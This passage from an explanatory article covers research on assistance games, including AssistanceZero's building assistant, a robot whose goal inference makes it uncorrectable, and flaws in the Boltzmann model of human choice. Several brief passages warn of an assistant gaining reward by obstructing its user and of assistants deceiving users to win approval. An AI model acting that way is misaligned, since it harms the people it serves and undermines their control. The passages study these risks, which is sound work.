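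The shared reward is 1 for each action that brings the building a step closer to the blueprint and −1 for each that takes it a step further away. Repeatedly placing and breaking the same block therefore earns almost nothing, unlike going in circles in the boat race.

PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, failed at this task. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. The reward also depended on the person's actions, which made it hard to learn which of the assistant's own actions were useful. Even with an extra training signal for correct blocks and a reward that counted only the assistant's own actions, the best version built only 7% of the house. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that rewarding only the assistant's own actions could be dangerous, because the assistant might gain by stopping the person from building.

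AssistanceZero separates working out the goal from deciding what to do. A neural network takes in everything that has happened so far and makes four predictions:

1. which type of block belongs at each location
2. what the person will do next
3. which of the assistant's actions look promising
4. how much reward will follow

The program uses these predictions to search through possible futures. It is based on AlphaZero, which learned to play chess and Go by combining a network with a search. AlphaZero can calculate the result of any move from the rules of the game, but the building assistant has to rely on the network's predictions of what the person will do and which house they want. In each simulated future, it picks an action for itself, draws a likely action for the person, and estimates the reward by averaging over the possible houses.

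Suppose the network assigns a probability of 0.7 to a location containing stone and 0.3 to it staying empty. Placing stone there has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3, or 0.4. If the probability of stone is only 0.4, the expected reward is −0.2, and the assistant should do something else until the person's actions make the plan clearer.

To decide which action to explore next, the search picks the one with the highest

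Q(a) + c × π(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

Here Q(a) is the action's estimated value on a scale from 0 to 1, π(a) is the probability the network gives it, N is the number of futures explored from this point, and n(a) is how many of those began with the action. With N at 100 and c at 1, the bonus for an action with a probability of 0.2 is 2 before the search has tried it and 0.2 after nine tries. The search therefore starts with promising actions and drops those that turn out badly.

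During training, the network learns to choose the actions that the search favoured. It also learns from the real blueprint, which the training program can reveal afterwards. With a simulated builder that imitated human players, the assistant built 27% of the house and cut the builder's actions from 200 to 158. It did just as well when Laidlaw and colleagues turned the search off after training, so the search was mainly useful for training the network. A version without a memory of earlier actions did not help the builder.

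### Simulated people to practise with

The assistant practised for about 8 million steps, so Laidlaw and colleagues needed simulated builders. They based most of these builders on just 18 recorded sessions with five people. An experienced player acted as the assistant in half of the sessions.

They tried eight kinds of simulated builder, including these four:

| Builder | Error in predicting people's actions | House built after 10 minutes |
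|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward (PPO) | 12.23 | 99% |
| Maximises reward (AlphaZero) | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitates people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitates people and searches | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

An error of 1.98 means the model typically gave the person's actual action a probability of about one in seven, while an error of 6.85 means about one in a thousand. The reward-maximising builders were much faster than people and behaved very differently. The pure imitators were too slow because their small errors built up, as in behaviour cloning. Adding a search helped them recover while keeping their behaviour close to a person's.

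Assistants that had practised with reward-maximising builders did worst when paired with other kinds of builder. Assistants that had practised with imitators that could search did best overall, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one of these imitators in their main experiments.

### Sixteen people and sixteen houses

They compared the resulting assistant with two alternatives modelled on the training of language models. One learned to predict a builder's next action without seeing the blueprint, and acted only when it was confident, like the autocomplete in a code editor. The other started from this model and learned to imitate the recorded human assistant. These are the results with the simulated builder:

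| Assistant | House completed | Builder's actions | Built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocomplete | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of a human assistant | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

The imitation baseline learned from only nine sessions with the human assistant, so more sessions might have narrowed the gap. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't test an assistant trained on human comparisons. They argue that people would struggle to judge single actions, such as whether the assistant should have moved left or up. The experiment shows that practising with a good simulated partner helps, but not whether assistance games are better than learning from comparisons.

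Sixteen people then took part in a study, each with a different house to build. After a practice round, they built their house four more times: alone, with the imitation assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert. The order varied, and they were told nothing about the assistants. Participants rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks with AssistanceZero than alone.

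Laidlaw and colleagues report that when a participant outlined a foundation, the assistant dug out the inside. When it had built the walls one block too high and the participant broke one of the extra blocks, it helped remove the rest. That one broken block was enough to change what the assistant inferred about the goal, with no change to its policy, whereas the robots that learned assembly needed many takeovers and further training to change their policies.

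This study is some of the best evidence that an assistant has to learn what its user wants. The same assistant helped people with different goals, and they taught it by building. However, the researchers assigned the houses, and giving the assistant a copy of the blueprint would have shown it the whole goal at once. The study didn't test whether asking a few questions at the start would have worked as well.

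Outside the study, many people don't have a blueprint in mind. A homeowner might need to see two sketches before realising that she wants a bigger kitchen. *DiscoverLLM* (2026) trains language models to help users work out what they want, and reports that this improved satisfaction and efficiency, including with real users.

### A robot that can't be corrected

An assistant can remain uncertain about what its user wants and still be impossible to steer. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) gives an example of a person and a robot taking turns to build one of two shapes from four blocks. Two blocks are already stacked, and it is the person's turn. An L needs one more block on top and one at the side, in either order. The other shape needs the next block to go at the side.

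Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for the other shape, and the person puts a block at the side. Someone who wanted the other shape would always do this, and someone who wanted an L would do it half the time. The robot's new probability for the other shape is

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.33

An L is still more likely, so the robot puts the last block on top and completes an L. If the person puts their block on top instead, the robot is certain that they want an L. If the robot initially gives the other shape a probability below one third, the person cannot get that shape whatever they do.

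Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot treat actions as deliberate signals. A person who wanted an L could have removed all doubt by putting the block on top. Since they put it at the side, the robot concludes that they want the other shape. This always works if one action can distinguish all the goals and the person knows how the robot will interpret it.

A person who doesn't think about signals may be worse off with this robot. If 80% of people want an L and half of those put their block at the side without thinking, it gets the shape wrong 40% of the time, compared with 20% for the ordinary robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that their robot gives people more control whether or not its model of them is accurate. That is true in this example, because people can learn to put the block on top when they want an L, but nothing they learn helps them with the ordinary robot.

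*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how a person and an assistant can learn to coordinate over many rounds. It compares their results with those of the best fixed pair of rules, one for how the person acts on each wish and one for how the assistant responds to each action. If there are ten possible wishes and the person and assistant have ten actions each, there are 10²⁰ such pairs. The paper's algorithms run in reasonable time and eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best pair would. Under a standard assumption in computer science, no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger share.

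But the person has to follow a prescribed learning algorithm too, and the assistant has to see the reward after every round. The person's wishes also can't depend on what the assistant does, which excludes the changes in taste that a recommender can cause. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that learning is fundamentally limited without this last condition.

### When people depart from the formula

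The main objection to all of this is that an assistant can only infer a goal if it knows how people with that goal behave. The usual model, called Boltzmann rationality, assumes that the probability of choosing an action grows exponentially with its value:

P(a) ∝ exp(β × Q(a))

If β is 0, the person chooses at random, and as β grows they choose the best action more reliably. With two options, the model gives the same curve as the Bradley–Terry formula. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that researchers have used the model to explain how people bet and which adverts they look at. The model also follows from a theory in which people can put only limited effort into finding the best option.

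The model can fail even in simple cases. If someone likes tea and coffee equally, it predicts that they will choose tea half the time. Adding a second, identical jar of coffee to the shelf lowers that prediction to a third, although nothing about tea has changed. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac avoid this problem by counting equivalent moves as one.

Consistent mistakes are more serious. Suppose someone prefers tea, but the tea is at the back of the cupboard, so every morning they take the coffee at the front. The assistant starts with a probability of 0.6 for tea and uses the formula with β at 0.1, valuing the preferred drink at 10 and the other at −10. It expects a tea drinker to take coffee 12% of the time and a coffee drinker to take it 88% of the time. Its probability for tea falls to 17% after one morning and below 3% after two. Although it was designed to be uncertain, it is now more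 than 95% sure of coffee because it treated one habit as two independent pieces of evidence. It therefore stops asking and makes the wrong drink every day.

*Human irrationality* (2021) compared several kinds of irrational behaviour in simulation. When the robot knew which kind it was watching, irrationality sometimes made a person's reward harder to infer and sometimes easier. Wrongly assuming Boltzmann rationality hurt the robot's inference far more than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a simulated person who could look only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward without seeing a better one farther away. The robot took this as evidence that the nearby reward was almost as good.

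Assuming that people choose perfectly would be worse than using the Boltzmann model. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that inference based on perfect choice tolerates no errors in the model of behaviour, while inference based on the Boltzmann model tolerates many kinds.

### Better models of people

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) allows for habits by proposing a model in which a person can make the same mistake consistently, and the assistant adapts to that person over a short period. In the kitchen, if the assistant assumed that the person always does what they did on the first morning, it would learn nothing new from the second. It would still put the probability that the person wants coffee at 83%, and would keep asking. The new model predicted human behaviour better than the standard one, but the paper left inferring goals to future work.

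Another idea is to learn people's biases along with their goals. Filan (2020), introducing an interview with Rohin Shah, explains that this is hard because people don't pursue their goals optimally and we don't know exactly how they fall short. Someone who takes coffee every morning could want coffee and be choosing well, or want tea and be choosing badly. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, report that attempts to learn biases from data have had mixed results, and call for models that vary with the person and the situation and change over time. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, note that inference can also fail when people are still finding out what they like.

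AssistanceZero's imitators don't rely on an assumed formula for how people choose, and the poor results with reward-maximising builders support that approach. But Laidlaw and colleagues could train the imitators only because they knew which house each player was trying to build. When an assistant must work out what someone wants from their life or business, nobody has recordings labelled with the true goal.

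They suggest that language models could fill this gap for chat assistants. One model would play a user with a written task, and another would judge whether the assistant had completed it. Because the judge would know the task, the assistant would earn less reward by deceiving the user than it does when the reward is the user's approval. However, *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) warns that real users rephrase things confusingly, skip steps and get frustrated, so an assistant that has practised only with simulated users may not be ready for them.

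*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) avoids inferring the goal. Its assistant writes only the parts of a program that are easy to predict and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer. In the kitchen, such an assistant would boil the water needed for either tea or coffee and let the person choose the drink.
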